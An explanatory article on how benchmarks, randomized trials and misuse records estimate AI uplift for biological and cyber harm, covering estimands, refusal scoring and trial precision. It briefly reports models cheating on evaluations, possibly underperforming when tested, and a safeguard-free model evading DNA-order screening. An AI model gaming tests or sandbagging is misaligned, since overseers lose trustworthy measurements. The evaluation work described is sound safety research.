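# Measuring whether AI helps people do harm: what benchmarks, trials and real-world data each estimate

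## What an estimand is, and why a test of AI misuse needs one

AI developers test new models before release to find out whether they would help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or defrauding large numbers of people. The release decision depends on how much more harm people with bad intentions would do if the model were released than if it were not. This causal effect is the model's misuse potential. Nobody can observe it before release, so developers, governments and outside researchers rely on indirect measures.

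There are four kinds of evidence on whether AI helps people do harm. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, without a human user. A single-model trial gives one group of people a particular model and compares their performance with that of a group without it. A pooled-access trial lets the treated group use several models as they like. The fourth kind is records of actual misuse, such as criminal cases or the accounts that a company has banned. A benchmark score describes a model, a trial result describes a difference between groups of people, and a misuse record describes events that somebody noticed. Because all four yield numbers, it is easy to mistake one for another.

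Developers' own rules don't always specify the comparison. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons. The threshold specifies the people and the harm, but not what those people would have used without the model. A footnote to a separate threshold, on novel weapons, does specify a comparison with a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023. If the comparison isn't specified, a developer could test the same model against a search engine, the models of 2023 or this year's competitors, and get three different answers.

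### What people mean by "uplift"

The effect of AI on what people can do is usually called "uplift", but organisations define the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, lists several usages. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the term for the ways bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic applies it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has used it for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which is not a measure of human performance. An earlier Anthropic threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the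 weapons work of moderately resourced states, but that phrase does not specify a comparison either.

The word "uplift" also presumes that the effect is positive. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The paper calls the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement from AI, but keeps it because the field has settled on it. A usable definition has to allow for such results, so uplift is the change in people's performance that access to AI causes, compared with a stated alternative, called the comparator. That change can be zero or negative.

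Even this leaves "performance" undefined. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition should follow from an explicit model of the risk, usually called a threat model, which describes who would attempt which harm, by what route and with what resources. If the worry is an unskilled person acting alone with little money, uplift might mean finishing a procedure with limited supplies and no new equipment. That outcome would be irrelevant for a state laboratory, which can buy supplies and equipment.

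### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Medicine had the same problem earlier, when drug trials would report "the effect" while measuring different things. In 2019 the ICH, the international council that harmonises drug regulators' rules, adopted guideline E9(R1) to address it. The American edition, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to measure. The estimator is the method of analysis that turns the data into a number, and the estimate is that number. If a trial's estimate is "three percentage points", a reader needs the estimand to know which effect that figure describes.

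The guideline also prescribes setting the question first, then choosing a design and analysis to answer it. If a team instead collects whatever data is convenient and then asks what the data might show, its method determines its question.

Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, describe two imaginary trials of the same online therapy for depression. Both recruit the same kind of patient, use a waiting list as the control and compare symptoms after eight weeks. Trial A records symptoms only while patients keep using the programme, and estimates the missing values from the data of people who were still using it. Trial B measures everyone at week eight, including those who quit. Trial A therefore estimates the effect the therapy would have if nobody quit, which may be much larger than a clinic would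 see, while Trial B estimates the effect of giving patients access, whether or not they quit. A chatbot is more like online therapy than a pill because its users also decide how much to use it.

### The parts of an estimand, applied to AI

The FDA guideline defines an estimand by the treatments being compared, the population, the outcome, a summary measure for the whole population, and a rule for handling events that disturb the measurement during the study. All of these apply to AI too, but most are harder to specify than for a drug.

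The treatment is a particular model version together with its settings, tools and safeguards, which are the refusals, classifiers and access limits meant to stop a released model from helping with harm. The treatment can change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who noticed the same model refusing more requests than before, and the team no longer had access to the earlier snapshot. If a provider keeps updating a model during a three-month trial, the trial estimates the effect of a changing service over those months.

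The comparator needs as much description as the treatment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a control group with "basic internet access" still leaves designers many choices, and that the right baseline may be hard to imitate. Another of Paskov's interviewees said that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to some earlier tool. Medical trials have this problem too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard guidance on reporting randomized trials, cites a review of 214 paediatric trials in which descriptions of standard care averaged 5.81 on a reporting checklist, compared with 8.45 for the treatments under study.

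The definition of the population has to include both how much participants know about the subject and how well they use AI. The outcome might be a written plan or a piece of physical work. The estimand also has to include the hours or weeks participants get and the calendar date. The date matters because both the models and people's skill with them change from year to year.

That leaves the disturbances, which the guideline calls intercurrent events: things that happen after treatment starts and that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. In an AI trial a participant may never open the model, or may give up on it after a refusal, and someone in the control group may consult a chatbot at home. The guideline offers five strategies, each of which produces a different estimand:

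- Use the final result regardless (treatment policy). Participants who ignored the model still count, and the trial estimates the effect of offering it.
- Ask what would have happened without the event (hypothetical), for instance if the control group had stayed away from chatbots. This takes modelling and strong assumptions.
- Make the event part of the outcome (composite), so that anyone who gives up counts as having failed.
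- Use only what came before the event (while on treatment), such as progress up to the day of a model update.
- Restrict the question to a group of people defined by how they would behave under either assignment (principal stratum), such as those who would use the model if they had it. Nobody can observe directly who belongs to that group.

If a participant stops using the model but still turns in a result, the estimand determines what the researchers do with that result. When someone leaves the study altogether, the result is missing, and the analysts have to make assumptions about what it would have been.

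### Potential outcomes and randomization

An estimand compares what would happen to the same people under different conditions. Let Y(internet) stand for the result that a given person would get with the internet alone, 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. Let Y(new) be the result that the same person would get with the internet and the new model. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of the model on that person is

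Y(new) − Y(internet).

The effect of a model on an individual can be 1, 0 or −1. It can be −1 because bad advice from the model can make someone fail who would have succeeded without it. We can't observe this effect for any individual, because only one of the two results, with the model or without it, actually happens.

Let p(internet) be the share of the population who would finish the task with the internet alone, and p(new) the share who would finish it with the model as well. The average effect is p(new) − p(internet), and researchers can estimate it by assigning people to groups at random. Skill and motivation then have no influence on who joins which group, so the success rate in each group estimates the corresponding share for the whole population. Researchers can't reliably estimate the effect by comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not, because those who chose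 it may already be more skilled or motivated. Testing the same people before and after they get access is also unreliable, because they may have improved with practice.

The reasoning also depends on two further assumptions. The first is that one person's assignment does not affect another's result, which is false if participants swap tips. The second is that everyone in a group receives the same treatment, which is false if the model changes for only some of them. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners struggled with both.

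A benchmark's target quantity is the success rate of a given model on a given kind of task under given settings. Benchmarks do not fit this scheme because they have no participants and no comparator, so their scores do not measure an effect on anyone.

### An invented example

These quantities can differ widely. In a made-up example, a new model scores 80% on a benchmark. Researchers then randomly assign novices to four groups, all with internet access, and give them a related task. The share who finish is 10% with the internet alone, 13% with the new model, 14% with the models already on the market, and 15% with those models plus the new one.

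| Quantity | Comparison | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model effect | New model (13%) against internet alone (10%) | 3 points | 1.30 |
| Pooled-access effect | Existing models plus the new one (15%) against internet alone (10%) | 5 points | 1.50 |
| Marginal effect of the release | Existing models plus the new one (15%) against existing models (14%) | 1 point | 1.07 |

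The 80% is not in the table, and none of the other figures can be calculated from it. The marginal effect is smaller than the single-model effect because novices could have got most of the new model's help from the existing ones. A pooled-access trial with just two groups, one given all the models and the other only the internet, would measure the 5 points correctly. It could not isolate the 1 point that the release adds, because nobody in it would have the existing models without the new one.

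Detecting small effects also requires very large trials. Researchers would need about 1,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of telling 13% from 10% at the conventional 5% significance level, and about 19,500 per group to tell 15% from 14%. In the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people.

The last two columns of the table summarise the same data in different ways. The risk difference subtracts one success rate from the other, and the risk ratio divides them ("risk" is epidemiologists' word for the probability of an event, here success). CONSORT includes a model example of a trial that calculates both, which is useful because a large ratio can accompany a small difference. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the risk but adds only 0.2 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 10 points but multiplies the risk by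 only 1.2. The choice also matters when someone applies a result to other people, because a trial on novices can't show whether the ratio or the difference would stay the same for them. Suppose trained biologists finish the task 40% of the time with the internet alone. If the novices' ratio of 1.3 held for them, the new model would raise their success rate to 52%; if the 3-point difference held, it would raise it to 43%.

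### Everyone assigned, or only those who complied

An intention-to-treat analysis, as CONSORT defines it, includes every randomized participant in the group they were assigned to. This preserves the benefit of randomization and, when researchers follow everyone up, estimates the effect of offering access. Heinrich and colleagues warn that the label alone is not enough. Both of their imaginary trials keep everyone in their assigned group, but they answer different questions because they differ in how they handle participants who quit.

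People often want the effect of using the model instead. A per-protocol analysis, which drops participants who broke the rules and compares the rest, can give a biased estimate of this effect because dropping people undoes the random assignment. If only the most diligent novices keep using the model, while the control group loses nobody, the analysis compares diligent people with average ones. FDA notes that the bias can be severe.

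A better method starts from the full randomized groups. Suppose only half the novices with access to the new model used it, and nobody in the internet group did. If access can change results only through use, the whole 3-point gain came from that half, and the effect among them was 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect.

Cheating complicates both figures. The control group in a drug trial can rarely get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot in the evening, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that bonuses for good performance give participants a motive to cheat. If AI helps with the task, hidden use in the control group narrows the gap between the groups and makes the model look less useful than it is.

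The effect of offering access is relevant to a release decision because releasing a model is much like offering people access to it. But a determined attacker will probably use the tool, so the effect among people who use it should be reported too. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that studies also confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after several more years of practice. Safety teams often want to know about future use, but a trial run today measures present use.

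### Three kinds of validity

A trial with a clear estimand can still mislead if it lacks construct validity or internal validity. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment, comparator and outcome represent what they are supposed to. If graders reward fluent writing, AI will raise the scores of written plans without making anyone more capable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound estimate of a causal effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference between the groups. Cheating, shared tips and uneven dropout threaten it.

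External validity is the extent to which the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and dates. It is the weak point of misuse research, because nobody can recruit real attackers, so students or professionals take their place. The choice of task also limits the result. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on routes the study did not test. The same guidelines give a template for claims that stay within these limits. Filled in with the invented figures, it would read, "Among novices attempting this task, access to the new model raised the success rate by 3 percentage points compared with the internet alone, over the period of the trial." A full version would add a confidence interval and state that any wider claim needs more evidence.

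To turn such a result into an amount of harm, we also need to know how often people try. Suppose people who already have the existing models make five attempts a year. The release adds 1 percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, so the expected number of extra successes is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Using the pooled-access effect by mistake would give 0.25 a year, or one every four years. Even the correct figure holds only if real attackers and their tasks resemble those in the trial, and if the release doesn't prompt more people to try.

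## Benchmark scores: what a model can do by itself

A benchmark score estimates how often one model, in one setup, succeeds on one set of tasks. If the benchmark has N tasks, and p(i) is the probability that the model solves task i, the target quantity is the average

[p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N)] ÷ N.

The setup covers everything that can change those probabilities while the model stays the same: the prompt, the tools, the amount of computing power, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For example, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked, which is often possible when breaking into computers but rarely in laboratory work.

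Readers can't work out the test setup from a model's name either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two forms, with different levels of safeguards. The two forms could get very different scores on biology or hacking tasks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several major AI developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Dozens of virologists supplied its 322 questions, some of which include images. Most are questions a student would ask a senior colleague about why an experiment has gone wrong and what to do next. According to SecureBio, the questions focus on virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and exclude general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. VCT therefore tests practical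 virology knowledge rather than the ability to plan a weapon.

Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74^5). Someone who judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would score 44%, twice as high.

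Those invented figures are close to the actual results from 2025. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested at the time, scored 43.8%. It got more than half the questions wrong, but it outscored 94% of the virologists when each was compared with o3 on the questions that virologist had answered.

The virologists' score of 22.1% also depends on the test setup, including how long they had for each question. A virologist whose own experiment fails can spend days on it, reread the literature and ask colleagues, and would presumably do better than on a test. So o3 beat experts under test conditions, which doesn't show that it would beat them at their jobs.

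Later models have scored higher. The 2025 figures below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an unofficial compilation. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the last figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
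| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so. Once a model has outscored every expert, the comparison with experts can't show further progress, although these models still miss nearly half the questions. The comparison is also rough, because experts often answer only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, another SecureBio benchmark, the only expert who beat the pre-release GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

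SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin this small can only reflect variation between runs on the same questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the problems that come up in virology laboratories, the standard error could be as large as 2.8 percentage points (√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322)). The ±0.3 margin is adequate for comparing models on this test, but too narrow for estimating how a model would score on virology problems in general.

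### Tools and task format

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as choosing good prompts and tools. It can change a score as much as switching to a newer model.

LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from 2024, and its successor show how much the format matters. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions to test ordinary research tasks, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol. In some tasks the model received the figure, table or DNA sequence it needed, while in others it had to search papers or databases. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 tasks that are closer to real work. Most need a written answer, and in many the model has to find the right paper or database entry by itself. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench,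 depending on the model and the type of task.

The questions about figures come in three versions: the model gets the figure, the whole paper that contains it, or neither, in which case it has to find the paper. Performance dropped from each version to the next. Web search and the ability to run code raised scores substantially on several kinds of task, and nearly erased the differences between models on DNA-sequence problems. GPT-5.2 Pro did badly on tasks that came with files because OpenAI's interface didn't accept those file types, so that low score doesn't reflect its ability in biology. The models in that study have since had successors, so the scores are dated, but newer models' scores probably still depend on the format of the task.

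Developers also modify benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that when OpenAI tested o3 on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, it changed them from multiple choice to open questions to make them harder and more realistic. That may well be a better test, but its scores aren't comparable with those from the original. One evaluator's scores for the same model can also differ. In April 2026 SecureBio scored the pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53% on World Class Bio. In June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. The version, the setup or the scoring must have changed.

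### What to do with refusals

Many models refuse questions that look dangerous, and testers have to decide how to score refusals. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, counting refusals as zero gives a score of (1 − *r*) × *a*. Leaving out the refused questions gives *a*, the refusal-corrected score.

SecureBio's results on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion to VCT about especially worrying viruses, depend heavily on how refusals are scored. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher refusal-corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If refusals were counted as zero, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, far behind GPT-5.5.

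Neither method gives the share of questions that a model could answer correctly if it refused none. The refused questions are probably not a random selection and might be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose GPT-5.4 got 66% of its answered questions right. Because it answered 65% of the test, it got 43% of all questions right (0.65 × 0.66). Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 43%, if it got all the refused questions wrong, to 78%, if it got them all right, and the data can't narrow that range.

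If refusals are scored as zero, a benchmark measures what the safeguarded product gives someone who asks plainly. To measure what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It set a new record on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though SecureBio judged its method inconvenient to use in practice. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the same task outright.

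A model can also refuse and still help. When SecureBio tested the pre-release GPT-5.5 on protein-design tasks, the model sometimes declined, suggested a harmless alternative, and then worked through that alternative in enough detail to solve much of the original task. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. The refusal-corrected score excludes all runs with a refusal, so here it omits some of the help the model gave.

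Refusals can also lower scores on tests that don't measure misuse. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes the testing company Vals AI's run of Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the two together scored 93.18%, the second-best result Vals AI had recorded on the test.

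### Leaked questions and cheating

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training and remember the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra might have come across those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new edition from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that edition, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may not explain the whole 61-point gap, since the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Even so, the 100% score alone would have led to a large overestimate of how well the model does on new problems.

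Models can also raise their scores by cheating, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the grading. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluator, found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider any of its own figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

### Ruling danger out

Since so much can distort a score, one might ask what a safety team could conclude from it at all. The usual answer is that a benchmark can rule danger out but cannot rule it in. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends a version of this: if a model does badly even after good elicitation, and clearly lacks some piece of knowledge, we can be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

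1. Anyone who used the model to cause this harm would need its help with a particular step.
2. The benchmark's tasks represent that step well.
3. The testers got close to the best performance that an attacker could get.
4. The model scored below a level that the testers had fixed in advance as too low to be useful.

If all four hold, the model does not make this harm possible by this route. When every step of a plan has to succeed, the plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If someone has no way to complete a step except through the model, and the model succeeds at it 3% of the time, one attempt at the plan has at most a 3% chance of success. But if the model succeeds at that step 97% of the time, the plan's chance could be anything from zero to 97%, depending on the other steps.

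A low score on laboratory troubleshooting is more reassuring about novices than about professionals. A novice may be stuck without the model's help, but a trained biologist may already know how to troubleshoot and want help with something else. The score also doesn't measure whether the model can help with other routes to the same harm that avoid this step.

The elicitation premise is the hardest to establish. A score from an ordinary test run is a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, tools or additional training might bring out more. Ruling out danger requires an upper bound, and the score can serve as one only if nobody could get much better results from the model. A developer also benefits when its model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and weak elicitation is an easy way to get that result. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform.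 SecureBio adds that wrongly judging a model safe could do far more harm than a false alarm.

A model's failure can be hard to interpret even when it isn't deliberate. In an article about tests in which models attack simulated networks, The Decoder points out that a failed run doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, better software around the model might be enough for it to succeed.

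How low a score must be to be reassuring depends on who is using the model. A model that is right one time in five is useless unless the user can recognise the right answer, in which case it is quite useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and disclose which safeguards were active during the test.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. To infer real danger from a high score, we would have to know that people could ask the model the right questions, recognise good advice, act on it and complete the remaining steps, and that they couldn't have got equivalent help elsewhere. A test without people can't establish any of that. Trials are needed to measure how novices perform on the same questions with a model, and whether good answers lead to good laboratory work.

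The strongest models no longer score low on biology knowledge tests, so developers can't use low scores to rule out serious risk from them. The same is happening with hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the top cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. Results like these remove a reason for confidence, but they don't measure how much harm the model would add.

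### Why use benchmarks at all?

SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has a stake in their value, but it accepts much of the criticism of them. The main criticism is about construct validity. A model that picks the right statements on a virology test might still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of practical work, and models can raise their scores by learning how test questions tend to look. SecureBio says the link between benchmark scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood". It also warns that a model's usefulness may jump suddenly at some unknown level even though scores rise smoothly, as happened with coding agents.

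The case for benchmarks is mostly about cost and speed. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a trial large enough to be informative, and running it on another model costs a fraction of the development cost. Researchers might manage one such trial a year, and developers release many models in that time. A benchmark gives comparable figures for all of them before release, when the developer can still change its plans. SecureBio likens benchmarking to testing a drug on cells in a dish, which is less convincing than a clinical trial but much better than theory alone.

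SecureBio also proposes using trials to calibrate benchmarks. Vaccine researchers can often measure antibodies in the blood instead of waiting to see who falls ill, because earlier trials have linked antibody levels to protection. Similarly, researchers could go through the records of a laboratory trial, find where a model's advice helped or misled people, and check whether a benchmark picks up the same strengths and weaknesses. If it does, they could use the benchmark score in place of a trial for the next model. This seems the most promising way to learn from benchmarks how much a model would help people. It will take several trials with models of different ability, though, because a single trial can't show how trial results change as benchmark scores rise. Scores could also stop predicting trial results if developers began training models to do well, or badly, on the benchmark.

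### Agents that do the whole job

All of this assumes that a person has to act on the model's answers, but in cybersecurity the model can increasingly act by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test hacking ability with self-contained puzzles, which were too simple and unrealistic (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). It therefore started building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In the earlier ranges, AISI placed vulnerabilities in a sequence for the model to find, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One imitated a small, weakly protected company, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

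On December 1, 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools.

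Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some headlines gave a shorter time, such as Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Five hours is presumably the fastest run, and the median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

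The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. The more serious limit is that all twelve runs attacked the same network. They show how reliably the model can break into that network, but estimating its success rate across companies' networks would require testing it on a sample of different ones.

Human skill matters much less here than in biology, where the results that a virologist or novice gets with a chatbot depend on what they ask and how well they work. If someone hands an entire break-in to an agent, their success rate with the new model, p(new), is roughly the agent's own success rate, regardless of their skill. For a person who would never get in unaided, p(internet) is zero, so the effect of access is about as large as the benchmark score. A professional who would succeed 60% of the time anyway could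 gain at most 40 percentage points. The benchmark therefore gives a rough estimate of p(new), but it doesn't measure what the attacker could do without the new model, including with other models.

OpenAI's Critical threshold also describes what a model can do without human intervention, or when given only a high-level goal. Testing the model alone provides the right kind of evidence for this threshold, and a strong result can support the conclusion that the model has the ability. The test doesn't measure whether the released product would cause more break-ins, because AISI ran it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. An attacker would need to get past those safeguards, choose a target and obtain some initial access to its network.

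The range was also easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no other AI responding to the intrusion. A team watching the network would have had plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour run. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. But real companies may be easier to attack in other ways, because they have employees who can be deceived and old systems that nobody has cleaned up. Zero Energy had neither, and it had no cloud services, which most companies rely on. Since these differences don't all make the range easier than a real network, we can't simply mark the result down to estimate how the models would do on real networks.

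In September 2026 the security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, the same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every run it completed. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the targets, the starting access and perhaps the elicitation were different, but Irregular's result did not generalize to AISI's network. AISI says the models could do better with larger budgets, better software around them or a person steering them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

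## Trials of one model: what access to it adds over the internet

Single-model trials about biological weapons mostly use scores that graders give to written plans, so the gain is a difference or a ratio of mean scores and not of success rates. If m(model) is the mean score of people who have the model and the internet, and m(internet) the mean score of people who have only the internet, the two measures are

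D = m(model) − m(internet)

R = m(model) ÷ m(internet)

A doubled score need not mean that anyone succeeds.

RAND published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the trial estimated the effect of the products available at the time, with their safeguards in place.

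The 36 participants in RAND's study produced only 12 plans, about four for each condition. With so few plans, a difference between conditions has to be very large, about 1.7 standard deviations, to be statistically significant, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4 at about the same time, but most later trials of single models have been small.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025

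Anthropic has run trials on its own models and reports them in the system cards it publishes with new releases. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only the internet. Outside graders gave the Opus 4 group's plans scores about 2.5 times as high as the control group's. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger protections.

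A second set of trials used a narrower task and more expert participants. To test Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte, a consultancy, designed the trial and the rubric, the list of points that graders look for. Scores run from 0 to 1. Graders also count how many of 18 possible critical failures a protocol contains, any one of which would probably make it unworkable.

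The table below also includes the two earlier models Anthropic tested on this task. Anthropic reports the ratios but not the control groups' mean scores, so the control column is each score with the model divided by its ratio.

| Model | Score with the model | Control score (calculated) | Ratio | Difference | Mean critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
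| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Participants with access to the model used versions without its usual safeguards, so the trial estimates the effect of the underlying model. The internet-only group represents conditions without capable AI. Anthropic measures success on these tasks relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when it first published its safety policy. The internet is an imperfect substitute for those tools, because a web search in late 2025 could return answers written by AI. If those answers helped the internet-only group, the trial underestimated the gain over the tools of 2023.

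### How precise is a ratio from 21 people?

Anthropic had announced in advance that it would consider a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with the model, an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither threshold, but its ratio was 1.97. Ten people had the model and 11 had only the internet. If one of the ten had scored about 0.1 higher, the ratio would have reached 2.

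A confidence interval shows how little the gap between 1.97 and 2 means. Suppose that individual scores in each group had a standard deviation, s, of 0.15, which is an assumption and not a published figure. With n people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[s² ÷ (n(model) × m(model)²) + s² ÷ (n(internet) × m(internet)²)].

For the Opus 4.5 trial, this is √(0.0050 + 0.0178), or 0.151, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.7. If the standard deviation was 0.20, the interval is 1.3 to 3.0.

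So a trial of this size can show that the model helped. Under the first assumption, the difference in scores is 0.33, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.47, well above zero. But the trial is too small to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2. Anthropic would have needed roughly 100 people per group to estimate the ratio to within about 10%, and even that would not have been enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

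Nearly four fifths of the uncertainty in this ratio comes from the control group (0.0178 out of 0.0228). That group's mean is lower, so an error of the same number of points is a larger fraction of it. For a precise ratio, a trial like this should put about twice as many people in the control group as in the group with the model. Anthropic's later trials instead put more people in the group with the model.

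### Why a ratio can double while every plan fails

The size of a ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If a fifth of the points in the virology rubric were for things that every participant got right, removing them would raise the ratio from 1.97 to 3.4. If Deloitte had instead added easy points equal to a quarter of the rubric's existing total, the ratio would have fallen to 1.6. The participants' protocols would have been the same in either case. A ratio of success rates doesn't have this problem, because a success rate of zero always means that no one succeeded.

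The maximum score of 1 also limits the ratio, which can't exceed about 2.9 with a control mean of 0.34. If the control group had averaged more than 0.5, the ratio could not have reached 2 even if every protocol written with the model had been perfect. A threshold of 2 therefore becomes harder to reach as the control group does better, for instance because it has more time.

Counts of critical failures are closer to what matters, but they aren't proportional to the chance of success either. Imagine that the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. If participants average f failures, the chance that a protocol has none is

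(1 − f ÷ 18)^18.

On these assumptions, the chance of a flawless protocol is about one in 76,000 with Opus 4 (8.4 failures) and about one in 1,100 with Opus 4.5 (5.8 failures). The newer model makes a flawless protocol about 70 times as likely, but we would still expect none in a group of ten people. Real failures are not independent, and if they cluster in the weakest protocols, flawless ones will be more common than the formula implies.

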